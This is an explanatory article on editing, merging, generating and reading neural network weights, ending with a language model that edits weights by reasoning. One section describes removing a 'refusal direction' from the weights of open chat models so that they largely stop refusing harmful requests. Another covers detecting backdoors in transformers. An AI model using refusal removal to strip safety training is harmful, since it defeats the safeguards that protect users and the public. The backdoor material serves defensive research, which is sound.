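Developers often fine-tune the same model several times with different settings and keep the best result. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the results instead:

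θ_new = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_K)/K

Suppose the best value for some weight is 1, and two training runs end at 0.9 and 1.2. If the error grows with the square of the distance, the runs have errors of 0.01 and 0.04, while their average, 1.05, has an error of 0.0025. Averaging works when the runs miss in different directions, and it doesn't require anyone to know what the weight is for.

Averaging two networks works only if each weight does the same job in both. Swapping the two middle units of the six-weight network, along with all their weights, leaves its output for the inputs 1 and 2 at 0.5, because the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. Averaging the original and swapped versions gives both middle units the incoming weights 0 and 0.625, and makes both output weights 0.5. The output is then 1.25, and the first input no longer affects it. The units in a layer of 1,000 can be ordered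 in 1,000! ways, a number with 2,568 digits, and two networks trained from different random weights will almost never settle on the same order.

Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model avoid this problem because pretraining has already given each unit its role (Crisostomi, 2026, *Model Merging*), and fine-tuning mostly leaves those roles in place. For other networks, researchers can first search for a way to reorder the units so that they match across networks. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several algorithms for this. Crisostomi's algorithm matches any number of networks at once and improves accuracy by up to 20% when merging five.

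The shares in an average needn't be equal. *BYOL* (2026) mixed Google's Gemma-3 4B with a version tuned for Chichewa, a language spoken in Malawi, using

θ_new = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

On MGSM, a set of maths word problems, the original model scored 11.2% and the tuned one 16.0%. Mixtures with λ at 0.6 or 0.7 scored 30.0%.

### Adding and subtracting what fine-tuning changed

Task arithmetic works with the changes that fine-tuning makes. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version gives a task vector, τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base. A merge adds several of them to the base:

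θ_new = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

If a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.3 in a maths model and 1.1 in a coding model, the changes are 0.3 and 0.1. With λ = 1, the merged weight is 1.4. Task vectors can also be subtracted from the base model, which becomes less toxic when the vector comes from a model fine-tuned on toxic text.

Gradients explain why such crude arithmetic works at all. If each task vector came from a single gradient step of size η, then τᵢ = −η∇Lᵢ, where ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the error on task i. The sum of two task vectors is therefore

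τ₁ + τ₂ = −η∇(L₁ + L₂)

which is exactly the step that training on both tasks together would have taken. Crisostomi shows that for longer fine-tuning this holds only approximately. Task arithmetic is thus a cheap approximation to joint training, made out of gradient steps that someone has already paid for.

The approximation can be poor. *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (2026) compares merging methods on seven language tasks. The separate fine-tuned models, each tested on its own task, scored 82 on average. A single model made by task arithmetic scored about 70, and one made by a plain average of the weights scored 56. A method that keeps some of the fine-tuned models' changes separate and chooses among them for each input scored almost 81, so most of the loss comes from forcing all the changes into one set of weights.

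TIES-Merging tries to reduce this interference by resolving sign conflicts. It first discards the smallest changes in each task vector. Then, for each weight, it picks the sign with the larger total and averages only the changes that have that sign. If three models change a weight by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3, the plain average is +0.1, but TIES-Merging gives +0.3. Another method, DARE, deletes a randomly chosen fraction p of the changes and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, it keeps a tenth of the changes and makes each ten times as large.

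More elaborate methods don't reliably do better. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four base models and twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions of each, not chosen to fit together. Only a quarter of the versions beat their base model on the average of 16 benchmarks. Merging all twelve by task arithmetic beat the base every time, by about 1 percentage point on average, while TIES-Merging gained 0.13 points. A method that evens out the strength of the directions in the merged change lost more than 5 points. The methods that moved the weights furthest from the base did worst.

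Some merged models perform much worse than either parent. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged a maths model and a coding model, both based on Qwen2.5-7B. The two parents averaged 61.5 and 64.8 on six tests, but the merged model averaged 49.5. It scored 22% on school-level maths problems, while both parents scored above 80%.

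Lee and colleagues found that they could often predict such a collapse from the weights alone. They measured interference, I, as the variance of the specialists' changes to each weight, and estimated the disturbance from a merge of K models as

c√(I/K)

where c is a multiplier on the averaged change. A threshold on this score caught five of seven destructive merges and raised no false alarm for the fifteen harmless ones. With the threshold fixed, the researchers predicted the outcomes of fourteen more merges and got twelve right. Counting sign conflicts, the problem that TIES-Merging was designed to solve, pointed the wrong way.

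The repair averages the specialists' changes to the base model's weights, sets every small one to zero and shrinks the rest. In a layer with 200 million weights, an averaged change is kept only if it is at least about six times the typical disagreement between the specialists. The repaired model averaged 67.8, more than either specialist, but mainly because it stayed close to the base model, which already scored about the same. The repair removed much of what the maths specialist had learned along with the damage. The repaired model solved 30% of a set of competition maths problems, compared with 54% for the maths specialist.

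### Searching for a merge recipe

A program can search for good merge settings, such as how much each model contributes. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, merged a Japanese language model with two English maths models, all descended from Mistral-7B. For each source model, the search chose its weight in the merge and the fraction of its changes to keep. The search ran 1,000 trials, scored each on 1,069 maths problems in Japanese, and favoured settings near those that had done well.

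The source models scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0% on a separate set of Japanese problems, and the merged model scored 52.0%. Much of the gain came from the search, since the same merging method with standard settings scored only 35.2%. Fine-tuning a source model on the same 1,069 problems gave 43.2% at best. The merged model also solved some problems that none of the source models had solved. However, an answer counted as correct only if the reasoning was in Japanese, so a maths model could solve a problem in English and still be marked wrong.

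Merging helps less when the parents are already good at the same thing. In *Darwin Family*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) searched over 14 settings, including one for how far to trust a measurement of each layer's importance. Their best-known merge scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while its parents scored 85.5% and 86.2%. The test has 198 questions, so the gain over the better parent is about one and a half questions. On MMLU, a broader exam, the merge scored slightly below that parent.

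Testing the merged models takes the most compute. Akiba and colleagues' search needed more than a million answers. A method in Crisostomi's thesis reduces this compute up to 50-fold by estimating a merged model's score from a small, well-chosen set of questions.

### Running the same layers twice

In 2024, a developer who goes by dnhkng repeated seven middle layers of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model without changing any weights. The resulting model, *RYS XLarge*, took first place on a public leaderboard of open models. According to its model card, scores rose by 2.6% on average, rising 17.7% on multi-step reasoning but falling 2.1% on following instructions.

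In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, dnhkng repeated the search on the newer Qwen3.5-27B, measuring thousands of layer arrangements and ranking two million more with a predictor that needed little compute. Simple repeats of neighbouring middle layers did best for the size they added. Running a single layer twice added 1.6% to the model's size and raised its score on a test of emotional understanding by 0.0945. Repeating eight layers instead of one increased that gain only to 0.1009. The tests were dnhkng's own, and the gain in arithmetic was much smaller.

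Other researchers found that plain repetition usually does harm. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) tried every block of layers in the small model Gemma2-2B, running each three times, and every version did worse than the original on a test of common sense. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, give a reason. A layer adds an update to the hidden state, and later layers expect one update of the usual size. If the block computes g(x), their method replaces one full update with K smaller ones:

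x_new = (1 − 1/K)x + (1/K)g(x)

Say the block multiplies its input by 1.5. Starting from 1, a normal pass gives 1.5, and plain repetition gives 2.25. Two half-sized updates give 1.25 and then about 1.56, which is close to the 1.5 that the next layer normally receives.

With this change, Qwen3-4B rose from 57.1% to 59.8% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Across 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 hardly changed and 6 got worse. The method is sensitive to how much of the network it repeats. In a smaller Qwen3 model, repeating four middle layers raised scores by 0.55 points on average, repeating six lowered them, and repeating the whole network led to a 28-point drop.

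These gains come from extra computation on every token. The weights already supported slightly better answers than a single pass gave.

### Rewriting a single fact

Merging models and repeating layers require almost no understanding of what a weight does, but fact editing started from a theory of where models store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, which changes one fact in a model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. To locate a fact, they ran the model on a prompt, then added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original hidden states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. The states that did so most effectively were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

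ROME treats a weight matrix W in one of these layers as a memory. A vector k that stands for the subject goes in, and a vector Wk that carries facts about it comes out. A short gradient search finds an output v that makes the model state the new fact. The edit is then

W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ/(kᵀC⁻¹k)

C describes which inputs are common in ordinary text, and makes the edit disturb those inputs as little as possible. The change has rank one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v.

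A small example shows the edit's precision and its side effects. Suppose W returns its input unchanged, C has no effect, and the edit makes W map (1, 0) to (0, 1). The output for (0, 1) stays the same because that input has no overlap with (1, 0). The input (0.6, 0.8) does overlap with (1, 0), so its output changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). An edit to one subject therefore also affects other subjects that the network represents similarly.

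ROME succeeded as an editing method even though its way of choosing where to edit did not predict success. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared where the noise test located each fact with where an edit worked best. The fact's location predicted almost nothing about the best place to edit, and knowing which layer usually works best was far more useful. An edit can work in a different layer from the one the test located because every layer adds to the same hidden state, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what another contributes.

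A later method from the same group, MEMIT, spreads changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. Making many edits one after another is harder. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that models edited with ROME or MEMIT gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, then suddenly collapsed. One would expect leakage to cause the gradual loss. If each edit shifts an unrelated output by 0.01 in a random direction, 10,000 edits shift it by about 1.

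AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) restricts each change so that it has no effect on a large sample of inputs the editor wants to protect. This helps a good deal, but only for what the sample covers. Tests have also overstated how well editing methods work. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time in realistic question answering, compared with 96.8% in earlier evaluations, mainly because the earlier evaluations had fed the model parts of the correct answer as it responded. The methods they tested failed badly after only 1,000 edits in a row.

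### Removing a direction

An editor can also delete a concept from everything a matrix writes into the hidden state. If the unit vector u is the concept's direction, the edit is

W_new = W − αuuᵀW

With α = 1, the outputs no longer have any component in that direction. For example, if u is (0.6, 0.8) and an output is (1, 2), their overlap is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2u from the output leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which has no overlap with u.

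Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found the refusal direction u by subtracting the average hidden state on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing u from the weights of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, made them largely stop refusing harmful requests. Their scores on most other tests hardly changed, though they did worse on a test of truthfulness.

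This requires some mechanistic understanding, since the editor has to know that one direction controls the behaviour, but the editor doesn't need to know how the network recognises a harmful request or what it does next. The edit also taught the models nothing new, because they could already produce the answers that safety training had suppressed.

### Deleting weights and reducing rank

Pruning makes a model smaller and potentially faster by setting some weights to zero, usually the ones already closest to it. In the six-weight network, that would be the 0.25, and removing it changes the output from 0.5 to −0.5. Large networks, unlike this one, have weights that can be removed with little effect. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, removed half the weights of models with about 175 billion parameters, adjusted the remaining ones to compensate, and lost very little accuracy. This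 took a few hours and required no retraining.

Rank reduction writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size, and keeps only the largest:

W ≈ σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights. Storing only 64 of its rank-one pieces takes about half a million numbers. Task vectors compress especially well. With T tasks, Crisostomi could reduce the storage for the task vectors by a factor of T and keep 99% of the accuracy of the image models tested.

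Deletion sometimes raises accuracy. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, reduced the rank of one matrix at a time and kept the reductions that helped. On a set of factual questions, the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, rose from about 13% to 24%. Llama 2, a stronger model, gained only about 2 points. The improvement was greatest for facts rare in the training data. The deleted components had tended to favour common words or wrong answers of the right type, which had outweighed a correct answer the model already held. The gains also depended on the task and the matrix, so the researchers had to search for reductions that worked.

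### New ability or a new arrangement

The Japanese maths model usefully combined skills that no single network had brought together, so it could solve problems that none of its sources could. That makes it the best case for these methods creating something new, but the merge added no new skills. Its recipe was six numbers, which hold about 60 bits of information when written to three digits each. Everything else the model needed was already in three sets of trained weights, one of which had been trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text.

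This also limits how many times an AI could improve itself by merging. Every task-arithmetic merge is the base model plus a mixture of the same task vectors, and merging two such merges produces another mixture of them. A search that chooses a separate share for each of 64 layers adjusts 64 numbers per parent, in a network that may have 27 billion weights. Once it has found the best mixture, further merging can't improve the model until someone trains a new specialist. Kim and colleagues did merge models that were themselves merges, but they acknowledge that the results depend on what the parents can do.

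Repeating layers and cutting rank both stop helping once the network has no more suppressed or half-finished answers to recover. ROME, by contrast, can add a fact that was missing from training, but someone has to supply that fact, and the damage to the network accumulates with each edit.

An editor that works out a separate change for each network may get further than any fixed formula. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026), GPT-6 Astra passed 92% of merging tasks and 66% of editing tasks on small networks. Fixed methods are already useful as a step in training a successor. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes how developers made a 48-layer model by copying layers 7 to 29 of a smaller one. The deeper model scored about the same as the original, but it gave the next training run a larger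 network that already worked.

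## Networks trained to read or write other networks' weights

Merging, fact editing and pruning all use formulas that people worked out. A network can learn such a formula instead, because weights are numbers, which a network can take as input and produce as output. Researchers train these networks specifically for this task, unlike the general-purpose language models that edit weights by reasoning. Nobody has to explain what the weights do, but the training takes a great many examples.

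### One network, many lists of weights

The main obstacle is the one that makes separately trained networks hard to average: hidden units have no natural order. A program that learns from lists of weights can't tell beforehand that two differently ordered lists describe the same network. Any of a layer's n units can come first, any of the remaining n − 1 second, and so on, which gives

n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1

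orders. A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 of them. The orders of separate layers multiply, so a network with three such layers has about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ equivalent lists.

Rescaling adds infinitely many more sets of weights that compute the same function. Doubling the first middle unit's incoming weights from 0.5 and 0.25 to 1 and 0.5 doubles its sum, and halving its output weight from 2 to 1 cancels the change.

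One remedy is to train the reading network on many reorderings of each example network. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, trained a network with 400 million weights to identify what other networks had learned. The examples were 60,000 versions of a small image network, each with 400,000 weights retrained to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of image. For networks it hadn't seen, the reading network's ten best guesses included the right kind 47% of the time. After Atkinson added up to 400 reordered copies of every example, this rose to 86%, and the first guess was right 71% of the time.

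Designers can also build the symmetry into the reading network. For example, the network could apply the same function to each unit's weights and add up the results. If the function multiplies the sum of a unit's incoming weights by its output weight, the first middle unit gives 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and the second gives 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. The total is 1 whichever unit comes first, and the rescaling above doesn't change it.

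In deeper networks, reordering the units in one layer also rearranges the weights that lead into the next. Many designs therefore treat the network as a graph, with units as points and weights as connections, and update every point from its neighbours by the same rule. Atkinson calls these designs elegant but slow and memory-intensive. Other designs share weights between equivalent positions, which is more efficient but usually requires careful work for each new architecture.

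A third approach is to reorder the units first, as in merging, so that every example matches one reference network as closely as possible. Gupta, Biggs and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepWeightFlow* before training a generator on collections of 100 networks. The reordering helped with the largest networks, which had about 100 million weights, but made little difference for moderate-sized ones.

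### Writing a whole network

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network, the target. As Han and colleagues describe, the target attempts a task with these weights, and the gradient of its error flows back through the target into the hypernetwork. Training directly updates only the hypernetwork's own weights, and nobody has to supply the right weights for the target.

In *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues gave a hypernetwork a prime number p and had it write a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by p. The results were almost perfect for primes used in training but only partly right for others. A larger hypernetwork from 2021 wrote all 24 million weights of a standard image network in one forward pass. Without any training, the image network had the right answer among its top five guesses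 half the time, according to Wang, Wang and Wang (2026) in *Position*. A successor from 2023 wrote weights that performed better than those trained for one pass through the data, so they make a useful starting point for ordinary training.

Other generators learn from finished networks. Diffusion models, familiar from image generation, learn to turn random noise into something like their training examples, and the examples can be weights instead of pictures. Flow matching is a close relative with simpler mathematics. Let z₀ be random numbers and z₁ the weights of a trained network. A point on the straight line between them is

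z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tz₁

where t runs from 0 to 1. The generator sees z_t and t and learns to predict the direction z₁ − z₀. If a weight starts at 0.2 and its trained value is 1.0, it has reached 0.4 a quarter of the way along, and the right prediction is 0.8. To write a new network, the generator starts from fresh random numbers and follows its own predictions in small steps.

RPG, a diffusion-based generator that Wang and colleagues regard as a milestone, writes image networks with up to about 200 million weights. It wrote one of them in under 90 seconds, and that network comes within a few tenths of a percent of the accuracy ordinary training achieves.

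A generated network can also score well because it copies a training example. In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined four earlier generators and found that nearly all their networks closely resembled particular training examples. For a generator of networks that represent 3D shapes, 94% of the output lay within a distance of 10 of some training network, although no two training networks were within 50 of each other. Three of the generators did no better than adding random noise to a trained network. The fourth did better, but its networks behaved much like averages of its training examples.

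The best evidence of something beyond copying comes from language models. Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026), in *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, trained 100 small GPT-2 models at each of three sizes. All the models of one size shared the first 85% of their training. For the rest, each had its own mixture of web text, books, mathematics, code and French. A flow-matching generator then wrote the complete weights for mixtures left out of its training. This table gives the average difference in perplexity (e raised to the loss) from a real model trained on the same mixture, in percent:

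| Source of the weights | 51 million weights | 124 million | 355 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another real model with the same mixture | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Generator | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Real model with the nearest available mixture | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Shared model before the mixtures diverge | 12.7 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| Single-source models averaged in the requested proportions | 14.9 | 15.5 | 22.3 |

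The generator beat both copying the nearest model and the fixed merging formula in the last row, though its lead over copying shrank as the models grew. A hundred networks differ from their average in at most 99 independent directions, and Biggs and colleagues kept the 50 most important. The generator outputs one number for each, and a fixed calculation turns those 50 numbers into 355 million weights. Every generated model is therefore a mixture of the trained ones, as in task arithmetic, but with better-chosen shares. The researchers also had to calculate the directions from all 100 models, including those held back for testing, which may have made the test easier.

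The generator did much worse when asked for a single kind of text, which is at the edge of the range of mixtures. Its score fell from about 0.7 to below 0.15, on a scale where 0 means that knowing the requested mixture did not help. An AI trying to produce a better network than any in its collection would have to go outside the range that the collection covers.

Collecting the examples also took a lot of compute. At each size, the shared first 85% of training and a hundred branches of 15% add up to almost 16 full training runs. A generated model saves only the last 15% of a run, so the generator would have to replace about 100 further branches to save as much compute as the first hundred used.

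These generators produce working weights without mechanistic understanding or a new training run. Nobody can explain those weights or the generators' own. But the generators learned from examples of working weights that gradient descent had already found in earlier training runs. Wang and colleagues conclude that generators mostly match well-tuned ordinary training but don't consistently beat it, and that writing a whole trillion-parameter model remains an open problem. Kimi K3 has nearly 8,000 times as many weights as the largest model that Biggs and colleagues generated.

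### Turning descriptions and documents into adapters

Networks that generate weights have had more practical success with low-rank adapters, which contain far fewer numbers than full weight matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as the matrix.

In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a hypernetwork that turns a description of a task into a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. The largest of its three versions has 55 million weights, according to The Decoder. A language model first converts the description into a list of numbers. The hypernetwork uses this list and a code for each layer to write an adapter for Mistral-7B. The adapted model then answers example questions, and the gradient of its error trains the hypernetwork. The researchers used 479 tasks with 128 examples each. They also tried training the hypernetwork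 to reproduce existing adapters, but this worked less well on new tasks.

*LoRA Adapters On Tap* reports average accuracy on eight tests:

- Mistral-7B without an adapter: 60.0%
- one adapter trained on all 479 tasks together: 71.9%
- an adapter written from the test's description: 73.9%
- an adapter trained for the test in the ordinary way: 75.8%

Most of the gain came from training on many tasks, since a single adapter shared across all tasks achieved most of it too. Tailoring the adapter to the new task's description closed about half of the remaining gap to ordinary fine-tuning, without using any examples from that task.

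A successor writes adapters from documents, so that a model can answer questions about a document without having it in view. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, ran the same language model in two ways. The teacher read the document and the question, while the student saw only the question but had the adapter. Training changed the hypernetwork, which has 309 million weights, to reduce

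KL(teacher's answers ‖ student's answers)

The alternative is to train a separate adapter for each document by gradient descent. On one set of questions about long documents, the results were as follows, where a score of 1 equals the model with the document in view:

| Method | Score | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the question to be asked | 0.901 | 40 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.857 | 0.2 seconds |
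| Gradient descent on 25 other questions about the document | 0.745 | 465 seconds |

The first method has an unrealistic advantage because it trains on the exact question the model will have to answer. Doc-to-LoRA is nearly as good and about 190 times as fast, because its hypernetwork is trained beforehand on millions of documents. The hypernetwork learns to reproduce what the model can already do with the document in view, so it saves time and memory but does little to make the model more capable.

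*SHINE* (2026) trains its hypernetwork on 6 billion tokens of pretraining text and reports no sign that the hypernetwork has reached its capacity. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) writes the adapters for all layers jointly, whereas Doc-to-LoRA treats each layer independently. *LatentSkill* (2026) turns written instructions for an agent's skills into adapters. *HY-WU (Part I)* (2026) produces the largest output so far, writing a new adapter for each request to edit an image. It reports an adapter size of 0.72 billion weights, for a model with 80 billion. The generator has 8.11 billion weights, about 11 times as many as it writes.

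Generated adapters differ from those that gradient descent finds. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, found that fine-tuned adapters for different documents hardly overlap, while generated ones are much more alike. Combining the generator's internal representations of the documents and then generating a single adapter also works better than merging separately generated adapters.

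### Reading weights

Predicting a single number from a network's weights is comparatively easy. A 2020 study predicted the accuracy of small networks from simple statistics of their weights, explaining at least 98% of the variation in accuracy. An AI could use such predictions to discard bad candidate networks without testing them, but a predicted score doesn't show which weights to change.

Adapters need some preparation before another network reads them, because the same change to a matrix can be factorised in infinitely many ways. For example, the column (2, 4) times the row (1, 3) gives the same matrix as the column (1, 2) times the row (2, 6). *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts every adapter to a standard form and then predicts, without running the model, what kind of task the adapter is for and how well it performs.

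Accurate answers don't prove that a reading network has worked out what the other network does. Atkinson scrambled the units in a layer without moving their weights to match, which should have destroyed the networks' behaviour. The reading network still named the original class far more often than chance, so it was relying partly on statistical traces of training. It also generalised poorly to networks trained to recognise two kinds of image instead of one, placing both kinds among its top ten guesses only 8% of the time.

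In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) taught a language model with 3 billion parameters to read transformers with about 2,000. The model's first task was to calculate a transformer's output from its weights. When it tried to calculate a whole block at once, its accuracy stuck at 45%. The block adds its result to its input, and guessing from the input alone is right 45.1% of the time, so the model had learned to ignore the weights. It reached 99% on new transformers only after ordinary code was used for the nonlinear steps and to call the model separately for each of five multiplications.

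The researchers then trained a model to answer questions about faults, such as units that never respond. They tested it on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular token. Its training had not included any backdoors. Given one clean transformer and one with a simple backdoor, it rated the backdoored one as more suspicious 93% of the time. This fell to 81% for a mixture of four kinds of attack, some designed to leave fainter traces. A statistical detector did better on the simple backdoors but worse than chance on those with the faintest traces.

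False alarms would still be a problem in practice. At a setting that catches 94% of simple backdoors, the model also flags 20% of clean networks. If one network in 100 has a backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged networks actually has one. Kabra and colleagues also found that a model that had first learned to calculate networks' outputs was worse at finding backdoors, scoring 73% on the mixture instead of 81%.

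Networks can also be trained to read changes to weights. Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method from 2025, trains models to describe in words how fine-tuning has changed their own weights. A self-editing AI would need a similar ability, but it would have to predict the effect of a change before making it.

Network size is a serious limit for all these readers. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* considers packing 4,096 weights into each token for a model that can take in 131,072 tokens, but only 6.7% of an 8-billion-weight network would fit. Training a reader also requires networks with known explanations, and no such collection exists for large models. The notes suggest training networks to follow known flowcharts, then training the reader to recover the flowcharts from the weights. It is unclear whether a reader trained on these artificial cases would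 also work on networks that learned from ordinary text.

### Changing weights during training or use

A learned optimiser replaces the formula that turns gradients into weight changes with a small network. This network applies the same calculation to every weight, taking the gradient and some of its recent history and outputting the change, so reordering the units makes no difference. Researchers train it over many training runs, rewarding changes that lead to low error. A learned optimiser still depends on gradients, so it is part of the training recipe, and an AI that invents a better one is doing successor training. VeLO, which Google researchers presented in 2022, took about 4,000 chip-months to train. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk et al., 2023) tested VeLO and found it no faster than competing optimisers at reducing the training loss.

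G.pt tries to update a network without computing gradients for it, by taking the network's current weights and a target error and writing new weights that should reach the target. *Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints* (2022) trained it on between 2.1 and 11.3 million saved states of small networks, depending on the task. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, the networks it generated scored 94.0%, compared with 94.4% for the networks it was trained on. G.pt was one of the three generators that did no better than adding noise.

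The most direct form of self-modification is a network that rewrites its own weights while it runs. Schmidhuber proposed one in 1993, with special inputs and outputs for reading and changing individual weights. In 2022, Kazuki Irie, Schmidhuber and co-authors introduced a more practical version, *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*. At each step, the matrix W multiplies the input and produces the ordinary output along with two vectors, k and q, and a rate β. Leaving out some scaling steps, the matrix then becomes

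W_new = W + β(Wq − Wk)kᵀ

If k has unit length, this moves the output for k a fraction β of the way from Wk to Wq. For example, if β is 0.5, the current output is 2 and the new value is 4, the output becomes 3. The change has rank one, like an edit by ROME, but W itself determines the edit's location, content and strength. W also produces the next k, q and β, so each edit can alter how the network makes later edits.

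The network doesn't need a description of itself to edit W. Gradient descent trains on many sequences to set W's starting values so that the edits W makes to itself are useful. Irie and co-authors tested the design on learning new image classes from a few examples and on simple video games. In these experiments the network used its edits to adapt to the task at hand, but W returned to its starting values after each sequence, and lasting improvements still came from gradient descent.

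## Language models that edit other networks' weights by reasoning

A network trained to read or write weights does one job and needs many example networks to learn it. General-purpose language models can now attempt many such jobs without special training. Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called this weight-space programming in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026). The language model works out what each part of a network computes, or should compute, and sets the weights accordingly, without gradients or a training loop. The researchers predicted that this would soon replace optimisers such as Adam and Muon.

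They gave GPT-6 Astra eight tasks:

| Task | Weights in the network | Help allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | none | 4 of 4 right |
| Name the shape an image network draws | 24,000 | none | 3 of 3 right |
| Name the language of a text network without its first and last layers | 7.2 million | Python | 6 of 6 right |
| Repair a network that drives a car | 172,000 | a record of one failure | success rate from 0% to 100% |
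| Write networks that play three video games | 20,000 | none | far ahead of a trained network in one game |
| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Python, up to 50 runs | beat small trained networks |
| Pick out a model trained to flatter | 270 million | Python | failed 4 of 4 times |
| Improve a language model's maths | 800 million | Python, up to 50 runs | from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objected to presenting these results together. Astra read raw weights without tools only in networks of up to 172,000 weights, and it used Python on every language model.

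The evidence also varies in strength. Takehi and colleagues published complete logs, which Maier (2026) used in *Weight-Space Programming* to separate measured results from anecdotes. Maier counts the repairs and the written networks as measured. For example, the repaired car network had failed in all 256 earlier attempts to back up and jump a ramp, and succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts after Astra changed 3.5% of its weights, though this was one edit on one task. The evidence from the naming tasks is a handful of right answers.

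### The edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small reasoning model that tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of tokens, as its documentation warns. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra's instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem but not how to fix it.

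Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed from the logs what Astra did:

1. It wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it.
2. It ran the model on all eight texts and averaged the hidden states at one layer, separately for the looping and the productive texts. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the loop direction u.
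3. It turned to a matrix near the end of a layer, in which each column is the vector that one unit adds to the hidden state when it is active. To these columns it applied the formula for removing a direction, where α is the multiple of each column's part along u that the edit subtracts.
4. It tried different values of α and different sets of columns on practice problems.

Editing every column in layers 15 and 19 with α = 1, which removes the direction completely, raised accuracy on the practice problems from about 9% to 33%. With α = 3, accuracy reached 48%, compared with 12.5% for a random direction. Astra finally chose α = 6 and edited only the 64 columns in each layer that contributed most to looping, which gave 55%. A column that used to add 1 along u now adds 1 − 6 = −5, so it pushes away from looping five times as strongly as it used to push towards it. Each column has 1,024 numbers,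 so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

On problems that Astra hadn't used, the results were as follows, in percent:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 answers cut off at the token limit | 93 | 33 |

The fall in unfinished answers explains most of the gain. Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit lets the model finish answers it could already work out. They also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, and its score went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

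*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) shows how much ability the loops had hidden. With thinking mode off, the unedited Qwen model scored 41.0% on MATH-500, and the edited model did no better. With thinking mode on, the edited model finished with a correct answer 52.1% of the time in Syed's test, using almost 22,000 tokens per answer on average. The edit therefore made thinking mode usable, and thinking added about 11 points.

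### How reliably Astra finds such edits

The result with 50 runs of the model was much better than those with fewer, but more runs did not always help. With 25 runs, Astra's edit scored only 14.1% on MATH-500, and its 39.9% on IFEval was below the 49.0% Astra reached with 10 runs. Takehi and colleagues made one attempt at each budget, so Maier could not tell how much of the differences was luck.

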